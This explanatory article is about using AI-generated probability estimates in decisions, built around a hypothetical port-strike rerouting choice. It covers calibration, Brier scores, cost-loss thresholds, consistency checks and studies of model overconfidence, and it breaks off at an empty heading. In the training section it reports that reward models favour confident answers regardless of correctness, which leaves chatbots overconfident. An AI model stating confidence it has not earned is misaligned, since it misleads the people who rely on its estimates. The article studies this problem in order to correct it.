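# Using AI-generated probability estimates for decisions: overconfidence, opaque reasoning and the limits of plain-English explanations

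## What an AI probability estimate is and how a decision uses it

A probability estimate from an AI system is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely an event is to happen or a claim is to be true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will produce one for almost any question, usually with a paragraph of reasons, and several companies now sell forecasting systems built on these models. People use these estimates to make decisions. Whether that is wise depends on what the number measures, how well past estimates from the same source have matched events, and how serious a mistake would be.

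In a hypothetical case, a firm has a shipment bound for a port where the dockworkers may strike. Rerouting it would cost $20,000 and avoid the entire $100,000 loss that a strike would cause. The firm's logistics manager, who must decide by evening, asks a language model how likely a strike is. The model gives a probability of 8% and three fluent reasons: the two sides have resumed talks, the union settled its last two disputes without a stoppage, and its members would lose a lot of pay by striking in peak season.

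Commercial systems already produce estimates in roughly this form. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, the system gave a probability of 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score any of the three estimates before 2040, and the two AI systems may well have drawn on the same articles.

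### Four kinds of number

The manager's 8% could have come from any of four procedures, and they do not measure the same thing.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picking one. One way to get an estimate is therefore to ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". For longer answers, researchers usually take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so that an answer does not score lower merely for being long. This token probability measures how likely the model is to produce those words in that context. It may track the chance that the words are true, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five small open models had given to questions from four test sets, and changed only the text in front of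 each answer when they read its probability. The mean probability was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, although the share of correct answers was the same.

The model can also write the number as text, as it did in the port example. This is the only kind of number most chatbot users ever get. The model generates the characters "8%" as tokens, like the rest of the sentence, and they need not agree with the underlying token probabilities. A model can also express doubt in words. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and had a separate model score the answers for hedges such as "probably" and "might". Those scores matched correctness better than the numbers the models wrote out.

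Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the confidence is f/n if the most frequent answer turns up f times in n runs. This is useful for measuring how stable an answer is, but it doesn't measure the probability of the event. Suppose the manager asks twenty times whether the port will strike and gets "no" nineteen times. That doesn't mean the chance of a strike is 5%. A model that estimated the chance at 8% on every run would answer "no" every time, because 8% is less than half, and the agreement would be 100%. These three approaches cover most of the research on the subject. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods of measuring a model's confidence and sorts the field into token-level, consistency-level and self-verbalized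 methods.

A forecasting system adds research and averaging. Murphy (2026) describes one in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The model takes at most ten steps on a question. At each step, it searches the web, opens a page, fetches data or submits a forecast. It also updates a note with its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. If a prediction market covers the question, the prompt includes the market's price. The system repeats the whole procedure five times independently and averages the results. On one question, all five runs started at 50% and then diverged as their searches found different evidence, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so a user who ran it only once could have received a number quite different from the average.

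In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report the same instability in a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They attribute it to randomness and to runs that missed a key fact or relied on a wrong starting rate. In their system, several agents research the question separately, a supervising agent identifies their disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, and a statistical formula then adjusts the result. The final figure from a system like this may match none of the individual runs, so there may be no single line of reasoning that leads to it.

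### The chance of the event and the chance of being right

When a question has a settled answer, any doubt reflects something the model lacks. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that a perfect system would solve a mathematics problem with 100% confidence every time. A strike is different because the union has not voted yet, so some of the uncertainty is in the world. A perfect forecaster who knew everything that can be known today could still put the chance of a strike at 8%.

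For a yes-or-no event, the probability of the event can be converted into confidence in an answer. An 8% chance of a strike is a 92% chance that the answer "no strike" is right, so a low probability and a high confidence can express the same belief. But if a manager asks how confident the model is in its 8% and it replies "85%", the reply is ambiguous. If it refers to the answer "no strike", it contradicts the 92% implied by the first estimate. If it means that 8% is about right, the manager still doesn't know within how many points.

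Dai and colleagues treat the event's probability as itself uncertain and describe it with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 100%. Two of their examples, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), both have an average of 60%, but the first is narrow, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the second is wide, at 20. For a firm that must decide today and cares only about its average costs, the two are equivalent. If the firm can wait, a phone call to the port is worth making under the wide curve, because it could shift the estimate a long way, but probably not under the narrow one. Dai and colleagues also trained a small model to produce such curves from another model's forecasts, and the width of the curve predicted forecasting errors more reliably than stated confidence did.

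### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A single outcome can't show that the 8% estimate was wrong. Even if the port closes, events with an 8% chance do happen about one time in twelve. People can only check a collection of estimates, and there are two separate things to check.

A source is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so that about 70% of the things it puts at 70% are true. It is overconfident when its probabilities are closer to 0 or 100% than the outcomes justify. For example, only 70% of the things it puts at 90% might happen, along with 30% of the things it puts at 10%. Many studies have found language models overconfident in the probabilities they write out, though Alur and colleagues report that models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error.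 To calculate it, they sort the estimates into bands, find the gap in each band between the average estimate and the share that came true, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates.

Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

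A model can rank events well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well. A model that returns 8% before every strike and 4% whenever no strike follows ranks perfectly, but a firm that took those numbers at face value and rerouted only above, say, 20% would never reroute a ship. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened, could repeat it for every port and be right on average, but this wouldn't help the firm tell one port from another. Calibration also commonly fails because base rates vary from place to place. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, note that a medical model developed where a disease is common may overstate the risk where it is rarer.

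The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and a lower score is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% probability, and seven of them happen. For each of those seven, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. For each of the other three, the gap is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The squared gaps total 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives each event 70% has gaps of 0.3 and 0.7, so the squared gaps total 0.63 + 1.47 = 2.10 and the score is 0.21. The second score is lower by 0.04, which is the square of 0.2, the difference between the 90% forecast and the 70% of events that happened.

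This holds in general. If a share q of the events happen and the forecaster gives each one probability p, the score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the squared calibration error. The term q(1 − q), here 0.21, remains even when the forecaster has the frequency right, and only discrimination can reduce it. A better-informed forecaster might give 100% to five of the ten events, all of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen. She is as well calibrated as the forecaster who gave 70% throughout, but her score is 0.12 instead of 0.21.

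Giving every event 50% always scores 0.25. The forecaster who gave 90% in the example also scored 0.25, so his 20 points of overconfidence cancelled the benefit of knowing that the events were more likely than not to happen. Scores also depend heavily on the questions. Where one event in ten happens, a person who gives 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks far better than 0.21 but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. In Murphy's tests, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance, so he compares two forecasting systems only on questions both have answered.

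### The decision threshold

To use a probability, the manager needs another number to hold it against. Weather forecasters have had a way of finding it since the early twentieth century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it in a few lines. Protection costs C whether or not the bad event comes. Going without protection costs L if the event comes and nothing if it doesn't, so when the chance of the event is q the average cost of going without is q × L. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than q × L, or in other words when

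q > C / L.

For the firm, C is $20,000 and L is $100,000, so the decision threshold is 20%. At a probability of 8%, waiting costs $8,000 on average, while rerouting costs $20,000 for certain, so the firm should wait if the 8% estimate is sound.

L must be the loss that acting would avoid. If rerouting saved only $80,000 of the $100,000, because some of the goods would arrive late anyway, the threshold would rise to 20,000 / 80,000, or 25%. The threshold also applies only if the firm cares solely about its average costs over many such decisions. Richardson shows that a risk-averse user, one for whom the large loss would hurt more than its size in dollars suggests, should act at a lower probability. If a $100,000 loss would bankrupt the firm, it might sensibly reroute at 8%.

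The threshold also determines how much an error in the estimate matters. Suppose the model's number is always 10 points too low:

| Model's estimate | True chance | What the firm does | Cheaper choice | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | waits | wait | $0 |
| 15% | 25% | waits | reroute | $5,000 |
| 19% | 29% | waits | reroute | $9,000 |
| 40% | 50% | reroutes | reroute | $0 |

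The error is the same size in every row. It costs nothing when the estimate and the true chance are on the same side of 20%, because the firm would have made the same decision with the right number. When they are on opposite sides, the average cost is $100,000 multiplied by the difference between the true chance and 20%. If the estimate is far from 20%, a moderate error won't change the decision, but a large one can. For example, if the model returned 5% and the true chance was 60%, waiting would cost the firm $40,000 more on average than rerouting.

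Van Calster and colleagues describe a real medical case with the same threshold. It involves two formulas for estimating a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on the records of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The formulas discriminated almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Patients are traditionally classed as high-risk if their estimated risk is above 20%. QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated, classed 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 as high-risk, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, classed 206. Choosing the formula with the higher AUC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men marked for treatment.

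An estimate is therefore useful to a decision-maker only if it can change the decision. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". Their benchmark is a user who knows only the base rate, and so always takes protective action if it is above the threshold and never does if it is below. If fewer than one in five disputes of this kind end in a strike, a firm with no forecast would never reroute, and the model's 8% doesn't change that. To be useful, the model has to give estimates above 20% before some of the strikes, without doing so too often when no strike follows.

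An average score such as the Brier score cannot show whether a model's estimates improve a decision, because it ignores the user's threshold for acting. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two models for a hypothetical disease that one in five patients has. One model overstates the risk and the other understates it. The understating model had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.154 against 0.171. The paper also compares their net benefit, which counts the cases a model catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how much a false alarm matters to the user. At a threshold of 5%, where missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the overstating model had the higher net benefit, 0.158 against 0.148. At a threshold of 20%, the two were nearly equal.

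Low thresholds are common. Richardson cites cost-to-loss ratios of 0.03 for raisin growers deciding whether to protect drying fruit and 0.125 for winter road-gritting. Users like these are most at risk from a source that puts a real danger at 1%, and such a source could easily have a good average score.

The manager does not need the 8% to be exact. Waiting is the wrong choice only if the true chance of a strike is above 20%, two and a half times the model's estimate. She therefore has to ask whether this model's estimates on questions like this one can be trusted to be closer than that, and whether the three reasons help her find out. She can check whether the union settled its last two disputes without a stoppage. But she cannot learn from reading the reasons whether that fact affected the 8%, or whether the model would have returned the same number if the union had walked out both times.

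## Asking for the estimate

The manager asked how likely a strike was but gave no dates. The 8% is hard to use because the manager can't tell which period it covers. Suppose the chance of a strike is the same every week and each week is independent of the others. If the 8% refers to one week, the chance of at least one strike in twelve weeks is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%. If it refers to the whole twelve weeks, the chance in any single week is about 0.7%.

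### A date and a test

A usable question sets a period and a test, so that two people who disagree now would have to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Here are two versions of the port question:

- Vague: "Is there likely to be a strike at the port soon?"
- Precise: "Will a strike, lockout or other labour dispute close the port's container terminal for 24 hours or more between 12 and 18 October 2026, according to the port authority's public notices?"

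The precise version covers the week when the ship is due to unload and names the source that will settle the answer. It also specifies a closure, because the manager needs the probability of the event that would cause the $100,000 loss behind the 20% threshold. A lockout, in which the employer shuts the gates, would strand the cargo just as a strike would, but a two-hour walkout would not.

Researchers test forecasting systems with questions of this kind. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes its questions from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no forecasting questions. One is whether a film will get 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, a score anyone will be able to look up.

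Irrelevant remarks in the prompt can also make the estimates less consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, sixty days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of various returns the next day. They measured how far its answers to related questions contradicted one another. Most of the irrelevant notes made the contradictions worse, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way". A note saying that the requester's gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects, as did a note expressing optimism. The manager should therefore leave out her own guess and her hope of avoiding the rerouting bill.

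Useful background can make contradictions smaller or larger. Andrews and Sarkar found that they shrank when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range, but grew when it named the company and included a news headline about it. This is weak evidence for including a count of past disputes at the port in the prompt, since it comes from one model and one kind of question.

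### Numbers or words

If the manager doesn't ask for a number, the model may tell her only that a strike is "unlikely". She then has to turn the word into a probability herself, and hers may differ from the one the model would give. Mayank Kejriwal, Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen measured this difference in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (npj Complexity). They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0 put numbers on 17 common phrases in dozens of scenarios, and compared the results with human interpretations. Ballon describes the experiment in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, written for the institute where Kejriwal works.

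The differences between people's and GPT-4's interpretations were statistically significant for 13 of the 17 phrases. The two matched closely for phrases at the extremes, such as "almost certain". People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when the reader assumes about 65%.

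Those models are now several generations old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared their numbers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and came close to the human averages on most of them, but their numbers tended to be higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. People also disagree about that word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%.

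If a model uses words as it defines them, a reader who sees "a strike is unlikely" will tend to imagine a smaller chance than the model would give as a number. Petridis and colleagues tested whether models do use words this way. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 percentage points of the original number on average. Four small models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

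Rephrasing an estimate can also mislead people, even when the meaning stays the same. In the human averages that Petridis and colleagues used, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. An average reader would therefore infer a chance of a strike 15 points higher from "the port is likely to stay open" than from "a strike is unlikely". With a threshold of 20%, that difference could easily change the decision.

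Tao and colleagues found that hedging language tracked correctness better than stated numbers did, which seems to point the other way. But a single model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedges in every answer, so "probably" was not interpreted by a different reader each time. Part of the advantage was also accidental. They found that small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no doubt, and the scoring model tended to rate those answers as highly uncertain. Many of those answers were wrong, which made the scores look better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study also used exam questions, which had settled answers, unlike a forecast.

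The manager needs a number to compare with 20%, so she should ask for one. The words around the number are still worth reading. If the model writes "8%" and then calls a closure "a real possibility", she can ask it to explain the mismatch.

### Getting a number that means something

The numbers models write are often coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The model used only eight different values on the whole set, and more than half the time it gave exactly 95%. The pattern was similar on the other three datasets and with a second model. If a model writes "20%" for both a 17% risk and a 22% risk, the reader can't tell them apart.

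Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model was nearly as likely to write 85% as 95%, the average reflects both, while the written answer shows only one. The method gave the best results in their tests and required no extra computation, but it needs token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

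Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) measured how confident six open-weight models were in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation and when the same answer came from a user. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was in the model's own turn. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

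To get a second estimate for the port, it is safer to ask the original question in a new chat, without mentioning the first answer, than to write, "A colleague puts the chance of a closure at 8%. Is that right?" Andrews and Sarkar's experiment with the 70% gut feeling suggests that a number in the prompt can distort the reply.

Authorship may not be the whole explanation. Kim and Kang gave models answers without saying who had written them and asked only for the probability that each was correct. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The models may have favoured answers they were already inclined to give. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, giving a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Spelling had a larger effect. When a trivia question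 had several acceptable answers, switching between correct forms changed the confidence by 11.4 points on average.

Because of this sensitivity, the method that works best with one prompt may not work best with another. Kim and Kang found that the change in preceding text that shifted their token probabilities also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated in eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset. They advise checking confidence scores with the prompt people will use in practice.

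A good calibration score also doesn't guarantee that the estimate depends on the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated method that reports how hard a question is and ignores the answer. Its calibration error of 0.01 and AUC of 0.83 are both good scores, yet it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. The paper also tests five real methods on nine models. Some methods that did well on calibration or ranking gave different confidence when the prompt was reworded, or barely changed it when the answer changed.

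*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes a correction that uses the model's own contradictions. A model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the figures shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that putting a claim in the prompt makes the model more inclined to accept it, especially when it knows little about the subject.

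Their method has the model produce plausible rival answers, called distractors, and rate each one separately. If c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and c₁ to cₖ are the confidences in the rivals, the corrected figure is

c₀ / max(1, c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ).

With the two birth years, the total is 120% and the corrected confidence is 60/120, or 50%. If the model also gave 40% to 1985, the total would be 160% and the corrected confidence would fall to 37.5%. If the model inflates its confidence in every related claim by the same factor, and the true confidences add up to 100%, the total equals that factor. The "max" stops the formula from raising the confidence when the rivals score low. In practice, another model gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. The final score is the average of the corrected confidence and a measure of how often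 the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

This method reduced calibration error by an average of 0.099 on one set of trivia questions and 0.092 on a harder set of factual questions, compared with the next-best method. It did better with ten queries than repeated sampling did with a hundred. However, equal inflation is a strong assumption, and all the questions were about facts, not forecasts.

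### Repeating, rewording and reversing the question

The manager can look for similar contradictions in a forecast. Suppose she asks the following questions, opening a new chat each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones:

| Question | Model's answer | Implied chance of a closure of 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| The precise question, five times | 7%, 8%, 8%, 8%, 9% | 7–9% |
| The same question in different words | 11% | 11% |
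| Will the terminal get through the week without such a closure? | 78% | 22% |
| Will a dispute close the terminal for 72 hours or more that week? | 12% | at least 12% |

If she had only repeated the question, she would have found the model very steady. In the third row, she asked for the complement, the chance that the event doesn't happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, but 8% and 78% add up to 86%. The 78% answer also implies a 22% risk, which is above the 20% threshold, so the firm would reroute on one wording and wait on the other. In the last row, the model rated a closure of 72 hours as more likely than one of at least 24 hours, which is impossible because every 72-hour closure is also a closure of at least 24 hours.

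Andrews and Sarkar measure such contradictions with bets. Suppose a trader could buy a ticket on each side at the model's prices, with each ticket paying $100 if its side wins. The two would cost $8 + $78 = $86, and one of them would pay $100 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent with one another. The test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it works even for a forecast about 2040.

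*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a way to turn the two answers into one. If a is the direct estimate and b is the estimate implied by the complement, the reconciled probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = √[ a / (1 − a) × b / (1 − b) ].

For 8% and 22%, p is about 13.5%, which is below the threshold. But the formula only gives a compromise between the two answers and can't show which was closer to the truth.

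Contradictions of this kind are common when researchers ask related questions separately. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 14 related questions about each stock. In one set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of return but 81.67% to the two combined, which should have been 78.33%. The average profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's contradictory estimates ranged from 0.2% of the money staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models that contradicted themselves least also tended to be the most accurate, but the differences in accuracy were much smaller.

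GPT-OSS-120B also gave identical answers on all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs removed little of the contradiction. A narrow spread shows that the model reliably gives the same number for the same words, not that the number is right.

Asking for every estimate in one chat hides much of a model's inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself less when each query asked for an event and its complement together, and hardly at all when one query covered all 14 events. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored the probabilities models gave to the possible outcomes of an event, found most of them highly consistent. The manager should use separate chats to look for contradictions. If she only wants figures that fit together, she can ask for them all at once.

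For forecasting systems that search the web, repeating the question is more useful, because each run may find different evidence. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several remedies on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with a search tool, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions. They had another model write the complements and other related questions, and then compared each remedy with the original forecasts:

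| Remedy | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in failures to sum to 100% | Change in nesting errors, like the 72-hour one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Adjust the numbers until they are consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Ask a model with no special training to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

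The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model produced the most accurate forecasts, but its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when Yuan and colleagues removed the forecaster's written reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the forecaster had written about the related questions, including the evidence it had found. If the manager's reversed question produced 22% because that search found a strike ballot the other searches had missed, averaging it with the 8% would discard the most useful thing she had learned.

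A wide spread is therefore worth investigating, especially when it crosses the threshold. The firm would wait on any answer between 5% and 12%, but if the answers range from 8% to 22%, the decision depends on how she happened to phrase the question or what one search happened to find. If she can't find the cause before the evening, she can average the estimates, but she shouldn't treat the result as settled.

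An estimate can pass every check and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. A model that has missed the strike ballot could return 8% for a closure and 92% for no closure in every chat, however the manager words the question.

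## Overconfidence in the numbers models state

To check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, and exams and quizzes supply thousands of them. They ask the model for an answer to each question and its confidence in that answer, then compare its average confidence with the share of answers it got right.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models and six tests. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All 11 date from 2024 or 2025.

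On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. The size of this gap depends on the mix of questions. If each test has equal weight, the figures for individual models average out at 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The differences between tests are more informative than either average:

| Test | Task | Right, average of 11 models | Stated confidence, average of 11 models |
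|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage, from a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guess the age at which a person will die | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Rate an answer that the researchers supply | 52% | 69% |

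The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in people in 1977. The simplest explanation is statistical, since accuracy fell by nearly 40 points between the science questions and the logic puzzles but confidence fell by only 7. A source that gave 85% as its confidence in every answer would produce the same pattern, even with no general bias towards certainty.

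The same test can be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles, four models got more than 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 86%, but it got only 36% right. GPT-o3's was 82%, and it got 97% right. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model returned a usable answer.

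On HaluEval, about half of the supplied answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the supplied answers was 96%, while GPT-o3's was 54%. The prompt described each answer as the model's own earlier answer, which may have raised these numbers, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

### Comparing confidence with a true probability

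Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to test whether a model's stated confidence in a single answer, such as 60%, is correct, which marking the answer right or wrong can't show. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables.

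For each age i, the tables give qᵢ, the chance that a person who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. To die at age i, a person who is now aged a must first survive every year up to i − 1. The chance of dying at age i is therefore

(1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁) × qᵢ.

The true probability that the guess is close enough is the sum of these chances for every age in the range. Suppose a woman is 100 and the model's guess is that she will die at 101, give or take a year, so the range covers ages 100, 101 and 102. With invented death rates of 35%, 40% and 45% at those ages, the probability is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.45, or about 79%. A stated probability of 95% would be overconfident by 16 points.

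This scoring rule departed from the preregistered plan, which was to mark each guess as inside or outside the range. The change removes luck from the score, so it probably improved the test.

The models stated 34.2% confidence on average when the guess had to be within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The questions differed only in the age, the sex and the number of years allowed, so a change of subject can't explain the hard-easy effect here.

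The reasoning models and the chat models made almost equally good guesses. On average, the reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% true probability of being right and the chat models' guesses had 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have had 56.8%. But average stated confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence was about 80% and hardly fell as the questions became harder.

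Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues found strong signs of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, they found such signs in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and its calibration error was still just 0.04, compared with an average of 0.15 for the chat models. The hard-easy effect also remained when they excluded every answer with any sign of memorisation.

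Newer models vary widely in how overconfident they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some could be answered only by someone who had been at the scene, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

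Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it got 55% of the questions right. Nearly all its confidence figures were close to 25% or above 80%. It belongs to the same generation as one of the two best models, so a user can't assume a recent model is well calibrated.

### What training does to confidence

A chatbot starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

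Earlier work found that this further training made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirmed it by comparing the base and finished versions of six open-weight models on a large multiple-choice exam. Measured by token probabilities, the finished versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their calibration error was 13.1 points higher. Stated percentages also became less accurate in all six models, and for the larger Llama 3.1 their calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.41.

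This comparison can't separate the effect of human preferences from the effects of the other training the finished models received. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct, which makes chatbots trained with these reward models overconfident too.

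Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can mark, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns directly from questions labelled with the right option, and used token probabilities to measure confidence. On a test of common sense, Qwen3-8B started with 80.5% right and a calibration error of 16.8 points. Rewarding right answers raised accuracy to 83.8% but reduced the error only to 14.8 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy only to 81.3% but cut the error to 6.0 points.

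Yaldiz and colleagues trace this overconfidence to the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. That reasoning has usually settled on an option by then, so the final token has a probability close to 100% even when the reasoning is wrong. Their results also show that further training doesn't have to harm calibration, because the effect depends on what the training rewards.

### Imitating how people express certainty

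Models may also copy the way people express confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people talk about being sure, but not how often they are right. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%, and people round in the same way. However, rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain a 25-point gap on the logic puzzles.

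Small models are also more uniformly confident than one would expect if they were just copying people. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

### Commitment and correctness

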